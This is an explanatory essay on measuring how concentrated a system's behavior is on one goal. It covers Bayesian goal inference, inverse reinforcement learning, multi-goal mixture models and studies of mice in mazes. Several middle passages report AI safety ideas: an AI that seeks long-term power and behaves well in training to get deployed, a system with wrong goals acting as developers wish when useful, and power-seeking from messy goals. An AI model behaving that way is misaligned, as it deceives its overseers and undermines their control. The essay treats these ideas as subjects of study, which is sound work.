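# Measuring how concentrated a system's behavior is on a single explanatory goal

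## Explaining behavior by a goal

People often explain what a person, an animal or a machine does by naming a goal. For example, they might say that a driver turned left because she wanted to get to the station. But the same turn fits other goals, since the bank and the school may also be to the left. A careful observer therefore assigns probabilities to several candidate goals, giving more to those that account better for the behavior. Concentration is how much of the probability lies on one goal, or on a few. A dominant goal is one that scores far higher than every other candidate on a stated measure. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have worked on parts of this problem, and they share a small set of tools.

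### From a goal to behavior and back

A goal hypothesis is a candidate goal stated precisely enough to predict what the system will do. "It wants to do well" does not qualify because it predicts almost nothing. Researchers usually formalize a goal hypothesis as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world or to each action in a state. A utility function does the same for outcomes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a study of how people infer goals from movement, uses a simple reward function for an agent moving across a grid toward a goal square. Until the agent arrives, each step north, south, east or west subtracts 1 from its total reward, and each diagonal step subtracts √2. Standing still also subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. From these numbers one can compute the best move in every square, and following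 those moves takes the agent to the goal by the shortest path.

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. The rule may be random, as when a machine goes left nine times in ten. A reward function ranks possible outcomes but doesn't specify what the system does, so connecting it to a policy requires a further assumption about how reliably the system chooses what its goal favors. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents take better moves more often than worse ones, and used a single number, the rationality parameter β, to set how much more often. An agent with a high β hardly ever strays from the shortest path, while one with a low β wanders. Some allowance for error is hard to avoid, because without it one wrong turn would permanently rule out a goal.

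Planning means working out behavior from a goal. Baker and colleagues call the reverse, inferring a goal from behavior, inverse planning. AI researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when they infer a reward function. This inference is much harder than planning. Baker and colleagues describe it as "ill-posed", meaning that behavior alone does not determine the goal, so the observer has to make assumptions about which goals are likely.

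### Bayes' rule and a robot at two junctions

Bayes' rule combines those assumptions with the data. The prior is the probability of a goal hypothesis before the observer has seen anything. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behavior on the supposition that the system has that goal. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the behavior is in. For any candidate,

P(goal | behavior) = P(behavior | goal) × P(goal) / P(behavior)

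where the upright bar means "given". The left side is the posterior, and the two factors on top of the fraction are the likelihood and the prior. P(behavior) is the same for every candidate: add up likelihood times prior over the whole list and there it is. Its only job is to make the posteriors sum to 1. The word "likelihood" causes some confusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the choice of term unfortunate but by now unavoidable. A goal has a high likelihood when it predicts the behavior well. It may still be a very improbable goal.

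Suppose a robot passes two junctions and turns left at both. An observer considers four possible goals for the robot, A, B, C and D, and gives each a prior probability of 0.25. At the first junction, goals A and B favor turning left, while C and D favor turning right. At the second, A and C favor left, while B and D favor right. Whatever its goal, the robot has a 0.9 probability of taking the turn that goal favors and a 0.1 probability of taking the other, independently at each junction.

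| Goal | Favors at junction 1 | Favors at junction 2 | Likelihood of left, left | Likelihood × prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | left | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2025 | 0.81 |
| B | left | right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| C | right | left | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| D | right | right | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The products in the fifth column add up to 0.25, and dividing each of them by 0.25 gives the posteriors. (That the posteriors equal the likelihoods is a coincidence of this example, in which the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to sum to 1.)

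An observer can also do the calculation one turn at a time. After the first left turn, A and B each have a weight of 0.45, and C and D each have 0.05. The second turn separates A from B, and C from D. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses this procedure for a pair of agents. It gives each goal a starting weight, multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action under that goal, and divides by the total. The starting weight is the prior times the probability of the instruction the observer heard, so words and movements enter the calculation in the same way.

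Comparing just two goals is simpler, because the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. A and B have equal priors and likelihoods of 0.81 and 0.09, so A ends up nine times as probable as B. This difference comes entirely from the second junction, since the first turn was equally likely under both goals. Unlike the posterior, the ratio does not depend on which other goals are on the list. If we add a fifth goal, E, that favors left at both junctions just as A does, and give all five the same prior, A's posterior drops from 0.81 to about 0.45, the same as E's, but A is still nine times as probable as B.

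Priors matter just as much. An observer who started with a probability of 0.1 on A and 0.3 on each of the other three would end with about 0.59 on A after watching the same two turns.

Baker and colleagues also use the posterior to predict an agent's next actions, averaging over goals weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the robot returns to the first junction with its goal unchanged. The chance that it turns left there is 0.9 under goals A and B, which have a combined posterior probability of 0.90, and 0.1 under C and D, which have the remaining 0.10. The overall chance of another left turn is therefore 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1, or 0.82.

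### Why one stretch of behavior fits many goals

The robot's first turn didn't distinguish A from B because both goals required it. Baker and colleagues found that people respond to the same kind of ambiguity. Sixteen participants watched an animation of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused at chosen moments. In some mazes, a solid wall stood between the dot and the two goals in the upper and lower right corners. The route around the wall was essentially the shortest path to both, and people gave the two goals similar probabilities until the dot had cleared the wall. Once it stepped up or down past the wall, they could tell which of the two it was heading for.

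When the experimenters cut a gap in the wall, people gave the lower goal a much lower probability while the dot was still making the same detour, because an agent heading for that corner would have gone straight through the gap. How much we can infer about a system's goal from a movement therefore depends on what else the system could have done.

The number of possible explanations also grows because there is more than one way to have a goal. Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may have had one destination all along and be pursuing it erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for the next one. The researchers built a model for each of these readings, and in the maze experiment the model that let goals change along the way came closest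 to people's ratings. This result is about how people infer goals, and it does not show that changeable goals are the right hypothesis for agents in general. The participants also had a lot of help, because the goals were marked on the screen and a cover story told them that each dot was an alien heading for one of the marked goals.

Language models come with no list of likely goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, for which feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. It is contested which drives a language model has, if any. Its beliefs are also uncertain, and different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. A robot that turns left may want what is on the left, or it may want what is on the right and believe the corridor on that side is blocked. The paper adds that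 many similar attributions may give identical predictions in every situation anyone cares about, in which case there may be no fact about which is true. Goals that give identical predictions in this way are equivalent goals, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

An explanation that attributes a goal to a system sometimes competes with one that attributes no goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of two tic-tac-toe players that play identically under the ordinary rules. One works out its best move from the rules by searching through the possible continuations, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. If the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. Describing the second player as a table is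 a device description, an explanation that maps inputs directly to outputs. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, this description predicts every move as well as "it is trying to win" does. Shah thinks people attribute goals in order to predict what a system will do in circumstances it has not met before, and the two descriptions make different predictions only in those circumstances.

Much of the recent interest in the question comes from a similar worry about AI training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn an AI system the highest reward in training. The system might seek reward itself, it might seek long-term power and behave well in training in order to be deployed, or it might have a collection of narrow drives that happen to suit the training tasks. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection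 model*, stresses that systems that behave identically in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on their motivations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point about monitoring that a system with the wrong goals could act exactly as its developers wish whenever that is useful to it.

These arguments concern what could happen and do not measure how often it does. The 2025 essay also does not conclude that training will produce the motivation that earns the most reward. Other factors favor some motivations from the outset, such as how simple they are to represent or how strongly earlier training on human text suggests them. The essay draws a rough analogy with Bayesian inference, in which success at earning reward is like the evidence and these other factors are like the prior. By this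 analogy, a guess about an AI system's motivation should come from the posterior, as it should for the robot.

### What to ask about a leading goal

An observer can predict a system's behavior without attributing goals to it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system, called stances. From the physical stance, one works out the behavior from the system's material makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though predicting a clock full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to do whatever furthers its goals given its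 beliefs. People predict one another this way, and a chess player does the same when predicting that the computer will leave a knight alone because taking it would mean losing a rook.

The intentional stance can be applied too easily. Dennett observed in a lecture that one could treat the lectern in front of him as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett rules it out because it gives no predictive power that the audience did not already have. Even for systems where the stance does add predictive power, he allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good and better than any others.

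A goal can lead its rivals by a wide margin without explaining the behavior well. For the robot, goal A is nine times as probable as its nearest rivals. But Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates the observer wrote down, however poor they all are. In this example, each of the four possible pairs of turns is the most likely pair under exactly one goal, so some goal would have had a probability of 0.81 whatever the robot did, even if it had tossed a coin at each junction.

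Much of the practical interest in these questions comes from whether a large lead is a warning sign. The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi raises this in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), where he proposes several scores for how well a goal fits a system's complete behavior. He writes that in some settings it matters whether a system has one clear goal, and that "maybe we're worried about the focus on too narrow a goal", but he does not argue the point there. He comes closer to an argument in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), where he claims that a system must be strongly goal-directed before it will protect itself or gather resources as a means to its ends, but that this may not be enough to make it do so.

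## A confident observer and a single-minded system

The posterior of 0.81 on goal A measures how sure the observer is that A is the robot's goal. It doesn't show that the robot cares 81 percent about A and 19 percent about other things, because every hypothesis on the observer's list had the robot pursuing exactly one goal. "Concentrated on one goal" can therefore mean that the observer is nearly certain which goal the system is pursuing, or that the system pursues only one goal, and either can be true without the other.

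Suppose the robot makes repeated trips through the two junctions and may take up a different goal at the start of each trip. All four combinations are possible:

| | Observer nearly certain | Observer unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot pursues one goal** | It always serves A. After three trips of left, left, the observer's posterior on A is 0.997. | It always serves A. The observer has seen one turn at the first junction and gives A and B 0.45 each. |
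| **Robot pursues several** | It serves A on half its trips and B on the other half. The observer has read the program that makes it do so. | It serves A on some trips and B on others. The observer has seen two trips and cannot estimate the split. |

The observer who has read the program is very confident that the system is split evenly between A and B, rather than unsure which one it pursues. A posterior over single goals cannot represent that belief.

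### Posterior probabilities and mixture weights

Write w(g) for the share of trips on which the robot pursues goal g. These shares are the weights of a mixture, and they are a property of the robot. If the robot has one fixed goal that the observer doesn't know, the probability of a series of n trips is

Σ_g P(g) × [P(trip 1 | g) × P(trip 2 | g) × … × P(trip n | g)]

where Σ_g means "add up over all goals g". If the robot instead draws a fresh goal for every trip, the probability is

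[Σ_g w(g) × P(trip 1 | g)] × … × [Σ_g w(g) × P(trip n | g)]

The first expression requires a single goal to account for the whole series. The second has a separate sum for each trip, so A can account for one trip and B for the next.

It takes more than one prediction to see the difference. Suppose Ann is sure that the robot serves A and B equally often, while Ben is sure that it has one fixed goal, equally likely to be A or B. Both expect a left turn at the second junction with probability 0.5. After the robot turns left there, Ann's forecast of a left turn on the next trip stays at 0.5, because one left turn is consistent with an even split. Ben's probability for A rises to 0.9, and his forecast rises to 0.82.

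An observer who doesn't know the weights w can hold a probability distribution over them. She is more certain the narrower that distribution is, but the robot is single-minded only if the w she settles on has one large entry.

Leaving mixtures off the list can mislead an observer badly. Suppose the robot splits its trips evenly between the two goals, and an observer who considers only single goals watches 100 trips. At the second junction, each left turn multiplies the odds of A against B by 9, and each right turn divides them by 9. A record of 52 lefts and 48 rights leaves odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of A. Unless the turns tie exactly, which has a chance of about 8 percent, one goal ends up at least 81 times as probable as the other. So the observer will very likely become almost certain of a goal that the robot pursues only half the time, and which goal that is depends only on chance.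 The even mixture, which the observer did not consider, predicts the 52–48 record more than 10²⁰ times better than A does.

### Estimating the weights from behavior

A driver may be trying to get to the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting the next. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use this example to motivate a version of IRL that sorts recorded trajectories into clusters, each with its own reward function. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, in advance. The algorithm starts from random reward functions and random weights ρ, and then alternates between two steps:

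1. For each trajectory i and cluster j, multiply the weight ρ_j by the probability of the trajectory's actions under cluster j's reward function. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1 for each trajectory. Call them z_ij.
2. Set each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all trajectories. Refit each reward function to make the trajectories as probable as possible, counting each trajectory in proportion to its z_ij.

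The algorithm uses separate values for an observer's posterior about one trajectory (z) and the weights of the mixture (ρ). If every trajectory has a z close to 1 for some component while ρ is spread evenly across components, the observer is confident about each trajectory even though the system's behavior is varied.

In one test, two simulated experts crossed a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm recovered both preferences from 12 unlabeled trajectories. One path from the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had allowed five clusters, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies, so counting clusters would have given five goals instead of two.

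The trajectories came from two single-minded experts, so the mixture weights describe the collection of trajectories. They would describe one system's motivation only if that system had produced all the trajectories.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to fix K. They used a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of dividing data into groups that sets no limit on the number of groups. Their algorithm revisits the trajectories one at a time and proposes a cluster for each. It proposes an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, and a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and eight other trajectories, six in one cluster and two in another, it proposes the larger cluster with probability 6/9, the smaller with probability 2/9,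 and a new one with probability 1/9. The better the proposed cluster's reward function explains the trajectory, compared with the current one, the more likely the algorithm is to accept the move.

On a simulated highway with three driving styles, Choi and Kim's method found 3.1 or 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior over rewards. The earlier algorithm, capped at three clusters, found only 2.2 because it tended to get stuck in poor solutions. In the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories from each of four players, Choi and Kim's method found five clusters. It divided the games of the player who likes killing enemies between two clusters and grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's. The method outputs the number of goals, but this number is only an estimate, and a larger α makes new clusters more likely.

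### Mice that change goals

Both methods assume that the goal stays fixed within a trajectory. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, dropped that assumption for mice in a maze. In the earlier experiment that supplied their data, two groups of ten mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one branch, while the other was not short of water and had no port. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trajectories, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, and fitted their model to 80 percent of them.

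The model gives each place s in the maze a reward at each second t:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k,t × u_k(s)

Each u_k is a "goal map" of how rewarding every place is with respect to one goal, and α_k,t is the weight on that map at time t. The weights can change gradually but not abruptly. Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one that peaked at the water port and one at the entrance, which served as home. The weight on water began high and fell while the weight on home rose, and after about six seconds home was the more rewarding place. The other group also had a home map, and an "explore" map that gave value to many places in the maze and very little to home.

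On the held-out trajectories, the model predicted the mice's choices much better than two standard methods that assume one unchanging reward function. An analyst who had tried only fixed goals could still have reported that one of them fit best. The six-second figure describes a typical course across trajectories that the researchers had selected for their similarity, so it may not hold for other trajectories.

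Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used the full recordings of the thirsty mice, without that selection, and cut them into 238 stretches of 500 steps. In their model, the animal switches between reward functions, with only one active at a time. They tried two to five reward functions, and three fit best: water, home and explore. They also let the reward depend on where the mouse had just been. In explore mode, the reward for a mouse at the water port was higher for leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

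A later model, described in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), replaces the hand-built memory with a small neural network that summarizes everything the mouse has done so far. Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 on these mice, against −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues (closer to zero is better). The fit kept improving as they allowed more goals, though the gains leveled off from four. They also used three goals, partly because the task has only two obvious events, drinking and going home, and partly to allow a comparison with the earlier work.

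Sheng and colleagues also applied the model to recordings of robot arms, where the score rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of leveling off. They describe the version with four goals (approach or depart, grasp, carry, idle) because with five or more the segments became too short to name. I would not call these separate goals in the way that water and home are, because someone who uses a robot arm to move a cup reaches for it, grips it and carries it for a single aim. Sheng and colleagues take the result to suggest that artificial agents also switch goals, but people were steering the arms by remote control, so any switching was done by the people.

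Most recently, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other behavior in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. They found that mice hunting crickets switch among a small set of objectives during a single hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed.

### When ten aims are one utility function

In the model of Ashwood and colleagues, a mouse has one reward function at any given moment, and that function is a weighted sum of two maps. Whether the mouse then has one goal or two is not something the formula can settle. The general case is a system with ten aims, each with its own utility function, that maximizes

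U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w₁₀U₁₀

U gives one number to each outcome, so it is formally a single utility function. An observer could assign a probability of 0.99 to U, and the system would still have ten goals.

Pursuing the sum of two goals can produce different behavior from mixing the behaviors that suit each goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that may want either a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, whereas a rat with the combined goal would collect all three.

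The difference is easier to miss with the robot. If it maximizes an even sum of A and B, the two goals cancel at the second junction and it turns left half the time. A robot that serves A on half its trips and B on the rest also turns left there half the time. Their behavior differs only if the trip includes another junction where A favors left and B favors right. The robot that alternates between goals usually turns the same way at both junctions where the goals conflict, going left twice with probability 0.41 and right twice with probability 0.41. For the robot with the summed goal, each of the four possible pairs of turns has probability 0.25.

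Whether a single reward function can express a system's aims is a mathematically precise question, but it is a poor test of single-mindedness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule for combining them into a ranking of all possible policies. They prove that one ordinary reward function can reproduce the whole ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function can express strict priority, where the second reward matters only for breaking ties in the first, or a rule that judges each policy by whichever reward it does worst on. So a robot that puts its battery strictly above its deliveries fails the test, while a robot that adds up ten aims passes, which is nearly the opposite of what a test of single-mindedness should show. A weaker standard, which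 requires only that the system's actual policy be the best one under some reward function, is even less useful because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state meets it.

One goal can also be rewritten as several. "Reach the northeast corner" is the sum of "get as far north as possible" and "get as far east as possible". A count of goals is therefore meaningful only relative to a list of basic aims that the analyst has fixed beforehand. Even then, the weights need a common scale, because multiplying U₃ by 100 and dividing w₃ by 100 changes nothing about the system. In their simulations, Ashwood and colleagues had to correct for such rescalings before comparing the recovered weights with the true ones. A more robust measure is how many of the system's choices would change if one aim were removed from the sum. If removing any one of nine aims changes almost none of the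 choices and removing the tenth changes nearly all of them, it is reasonable to call the system single-minded.

A system can also maximize a weighted sum of goals because it doesn't know which goal is correct. When the learner of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues imitates a new expert whose goal it cannot identify, it averages the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and maximizes the average. It therefore acts on a blend of goals even if the expert had one simple goal. An agent that is uncertain about its own objective may do the same.

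### Clean and messy goal-directedness

So far, a system's goals have meant whatever reward functions best account for its behavior. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how goals might be implemented inside the system. In what he calls clean goal-directedness, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using a model of the world and an ability to work out how to achieve a goal. Changing the contents of the slot would make the same engine pursue something else. In messy goal-directedness, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

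Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, often well enough to succeed on the first try. The same person may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar. He expects both tendencies in AI systems, because flexible reasoning helps in varied environments, while rules of thumb are faster for a narrow range of tasks. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but then do badly with cryptocurrency.

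How clean a system is doesn't determine how many goals it has. A clean system could have the ten-part sum in its slot, and a messy one could look as if it wanted a single thing in all the situations observed so far. An observer who sees only the behavior may assign a probability of 0.99 to one goal in either case. As with the two tic-tac-toe players, the difference between the systems would appear in unfamiliar situations.

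Messiness also undermines the idea that a system can pursue any goal equally well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages for charity, and Fred loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion slows him down and distracts him. Bob's values and abilities are partly the same thing, so no one could change his goal without changing other things about him.

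Practical AI systems need not be organized around a single objective. One that starts with internal conflicts may resolve them over time, and the result may depend on details that its early behavior doesn't reveal. Carlsmith considers this kind of messiness quite compatible with seeking power, and gives humans as an example.

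## How Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning narrows the candidates

The robot's observer had only four goals to compare, but there are usually far more candidates, because any way of assigning numbers to states of the world is a possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to apply Bayes' rule to all of them. They begin with an agent that keeps going back to state s₁, where its usual action leads at random to s₁, s₂ or s₃. The agent may value s₁ itself, or it may go there to reach s₂ or s₃. Because the behavior fits all three explanations, the method returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer.

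### The prior and the likelihood

In this method a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state, and the prior is a distribution over these lists. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can treat every value between two limits as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, a prior that peaks at zero is more suitable. If the agent seems to be heading for a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which each state is probably either very valuable or worth very little.

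The likelihood depends on Q*(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching its charger, and each step it takes multiplies that reward by 0.9. A left turn gets it there in two steps, so Q* for left is 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. A right turn leads into a dead end, so the robot needs four steps, and Q* for right is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6.

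The better an action is by this measure, the more likely the agent is to take it:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q*(s, a′))

Here R is the reward function, the sum is over all actions available in s, and α is the rationality parameter, which Baker and colleagues and most later papers call β. With two actions, only the gap between their Q* values matters. The gap for the charger is 1.54, so the robot turns left half the time if α is 0, 82 percent of the time if α is 1, and 99 percent of the time if α is 3. Such an agent is more likely to choose a worse action when its Q* value is only slightly lower.

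Multiplying these probabilities over a series of actions, as the robot's observer did at the two junctions, requires two assumptions. The agent must be trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and its policy must not change over time or depend on what happened earlier. The mice that switched from wanting water to wanting to go home violate the second assumption.

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant. Ramachandran and Amir also treat the denominator in the formula above as a constant when they compare reward functions, although it depends on R. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q*, and so raises the numerator, without changing any of the agent's choices. Later papers, such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), include the full denominator, which cancels the increase.

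### A walk through the reward functions

To turn these products into probabilities, one would have to add them up over every possible reward function, which is rarely feasible. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders among reward functions in such a way that it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Lay a fine grid over the possible reward functions, start at a random point R, and work out the best policy for it.
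2. Pick a neighboring point R′ at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one under R′. If it isn't, update it.
4. If R′ has a higher posterior than R, move there. If it has a lower one, move there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors, and otherwise stay put.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses only ratios, so the unknown constant cancels. If the robot's goals A and B were the only two points, the walk would always accept a move from B to A and would accept one in nine moves from A to B. In the long run it would spend nine times as long at A, which is the correct ratio. Computing Q* requires solving a planning problem, but step 3 avoids most of that computation because neighboring reward functions are so similar that the old policy usually needs only a small adjustment.

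Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior and a suitably small range of rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent that did not follow the exponential rule exactly. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier, non-Bayesian algorithm. The posterior typically has several peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir consider its mean more representative than its highest point. Measuring how concentrated the posterior is requires the whole set of samples, because neither the mean nor the highest point contains that information.

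### How much the assumed reliability matters

The robot's observer assumed that the robot takes the turn its goal favors 90 percent of the time. If she assumes 60 percent instead, the likelihood of left, left becomes 0.36 under A, 0.24 under B, 0.24 under C and 0.16 under D. The posterior on A falls from 0.81 to 0.36, although the robot's behavior is the same.

| Assumed reliability | α × gap in Q* | Posterior on A | A's lead over B |
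|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 9 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 99 times |

The two turns don't help the observer choose a row, because the probability of left, left, averaged over the four goals, is 0.25 whatever the reliability. Repeated trips would help, since a robot that turns left at both junctions on ten consecutive trips is probably reliable.

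In general, however, even unlimited data do not fully determine α. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a closely related kind of agent, behavior depends on the reward only through its product with the rationality parameter. Doubling every reward and halving α therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. A strong, consistent preference for left could mean that left is much more rewarding or that the agent is sensitive to small differences in reward.

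Researchers usually just choose a value for the expert's rationality parameter. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that they know it and note that this is the usual practice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the same practice in work that infers rewards from people's choices between an AI model's outputs, where one fixed value represents how noisy all the feedback is. It proposes adjusting the value so that less trustworthy judgments count for less.

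The exponential rule is an idealization. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent could follow it perfectly only by knowing the exact value of every action, which a person or a system that is still learning is unlikely to know. The paper also shows that some error is useful to an observer, because an agent that always takes the best action never reveals how it ranks the others.

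### What makes a posterior narrow

Observing more behavior narrows the posterior when the choices distinguish between the candidates. If the robot makes a second trip and turns left twice again, the probability of A rises from 0.81 to 0.976. If it had instead turned left a hundred times at the first junction and never reached the second, A and B would each have a probability of 0.5.

An expert's choices can be hard to predict without being informative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues study how to select the starting points from which an expert should give demonstrations. One of their test worlds is a grid with a jail in the corner that the agent can never leave. Every action in the jail has the same value, so the expert moves at random there, and the observer can't predict its moves even after learning more about the reward. An earlier method requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's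 actions are hardest to predict, so it can get stuck requesting them from the jail forever. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues instead select the starting points from which they expect to learn most about the reward.

The observer can also narrow the posterior by changing the assumptions, without seeing any more behavior. Raising the assumed reliability to 0.99 puts A at 0.98. Keeping the reliability at 0.9 but starting with a prior of 0.9 on A, with the rest divided equally among the other goals, puts A at 0.991 after the same two turns. Such settings can be reasonable, for instance if the observer has read the robot's code, but they are not evidence from its behavior. Someone who reads only the final 0.98 can't tell how much of it came from the robot's behavior and how much from the settings. Repeating the calculation with a lower α and a flatter prior shows whether the same goal still leads.

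An agent's reward for the same action can vary between occasions even when the posterior over reward functions is narrow. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) stress in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian methods normally express uncertainty about a fixed reward function, whereas the reward itself may vary. Their example is dopamine signals in animals, which differ considerably between trials. Methods that use only expected reward cannot distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same average.

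### Approximations that come out too narrow

PolicyWalk slows down as the number of states grows because it has to keep replanning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a faster sampler, ValueWalk, that moves among Q* values instead of rewards. Computing Q* from rewards requires planning, but an action's reward can be computed from Q* by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from the action's Q*.

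Samplers of this kind make no assumption about the shape of the posterior, but they can mislead an analyst who stops them early. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) pooled 20 trajectories from two simulated experts, one that liked red objects and one that avoided them. They used a version of Choi and Kim's method to infer how many reward functions had produced the data. In tuning runs with 300 passes through the data, the sampler ended on three reward functions and sorted the trajectories poorly. It gave the same wrong answer under three different settings of the prior. An analyst could easily have taken this agreement as confirmation, but all the runs used the same random seed. In the main run, with 500 passes, the sampler found the correct two reward functions and sorted every trajectory correctly.

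A faster alternative is variational inference, which Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, describe in a review. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, often Gaussian bell curves, and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

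KL(q‖p) = Σ_g q(g) × log[q(g) / p(g)]

The KL divergence from the approximation q to the posterior p, KL(q‖p), is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes very large if q gives substantial probability to a goal that has almost none under p. A goal with zero probability under q adds nothing to the sum, even if its probability under p is high, so minimizing the divergence tends to produce approximations that are too narrow rather than too wide.

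Zhou and colleagues note that Gaussians poorly approximate distributions with several peaks. This can distort a comparison of goals. If three reward functions in a row have posterior probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, the closest distribution with a single peak puts about 0.78 on one of the outer reward functions and 0.11 on each of the other two. An exact tie between the outer two becomes a sevenfold lead for one of them.

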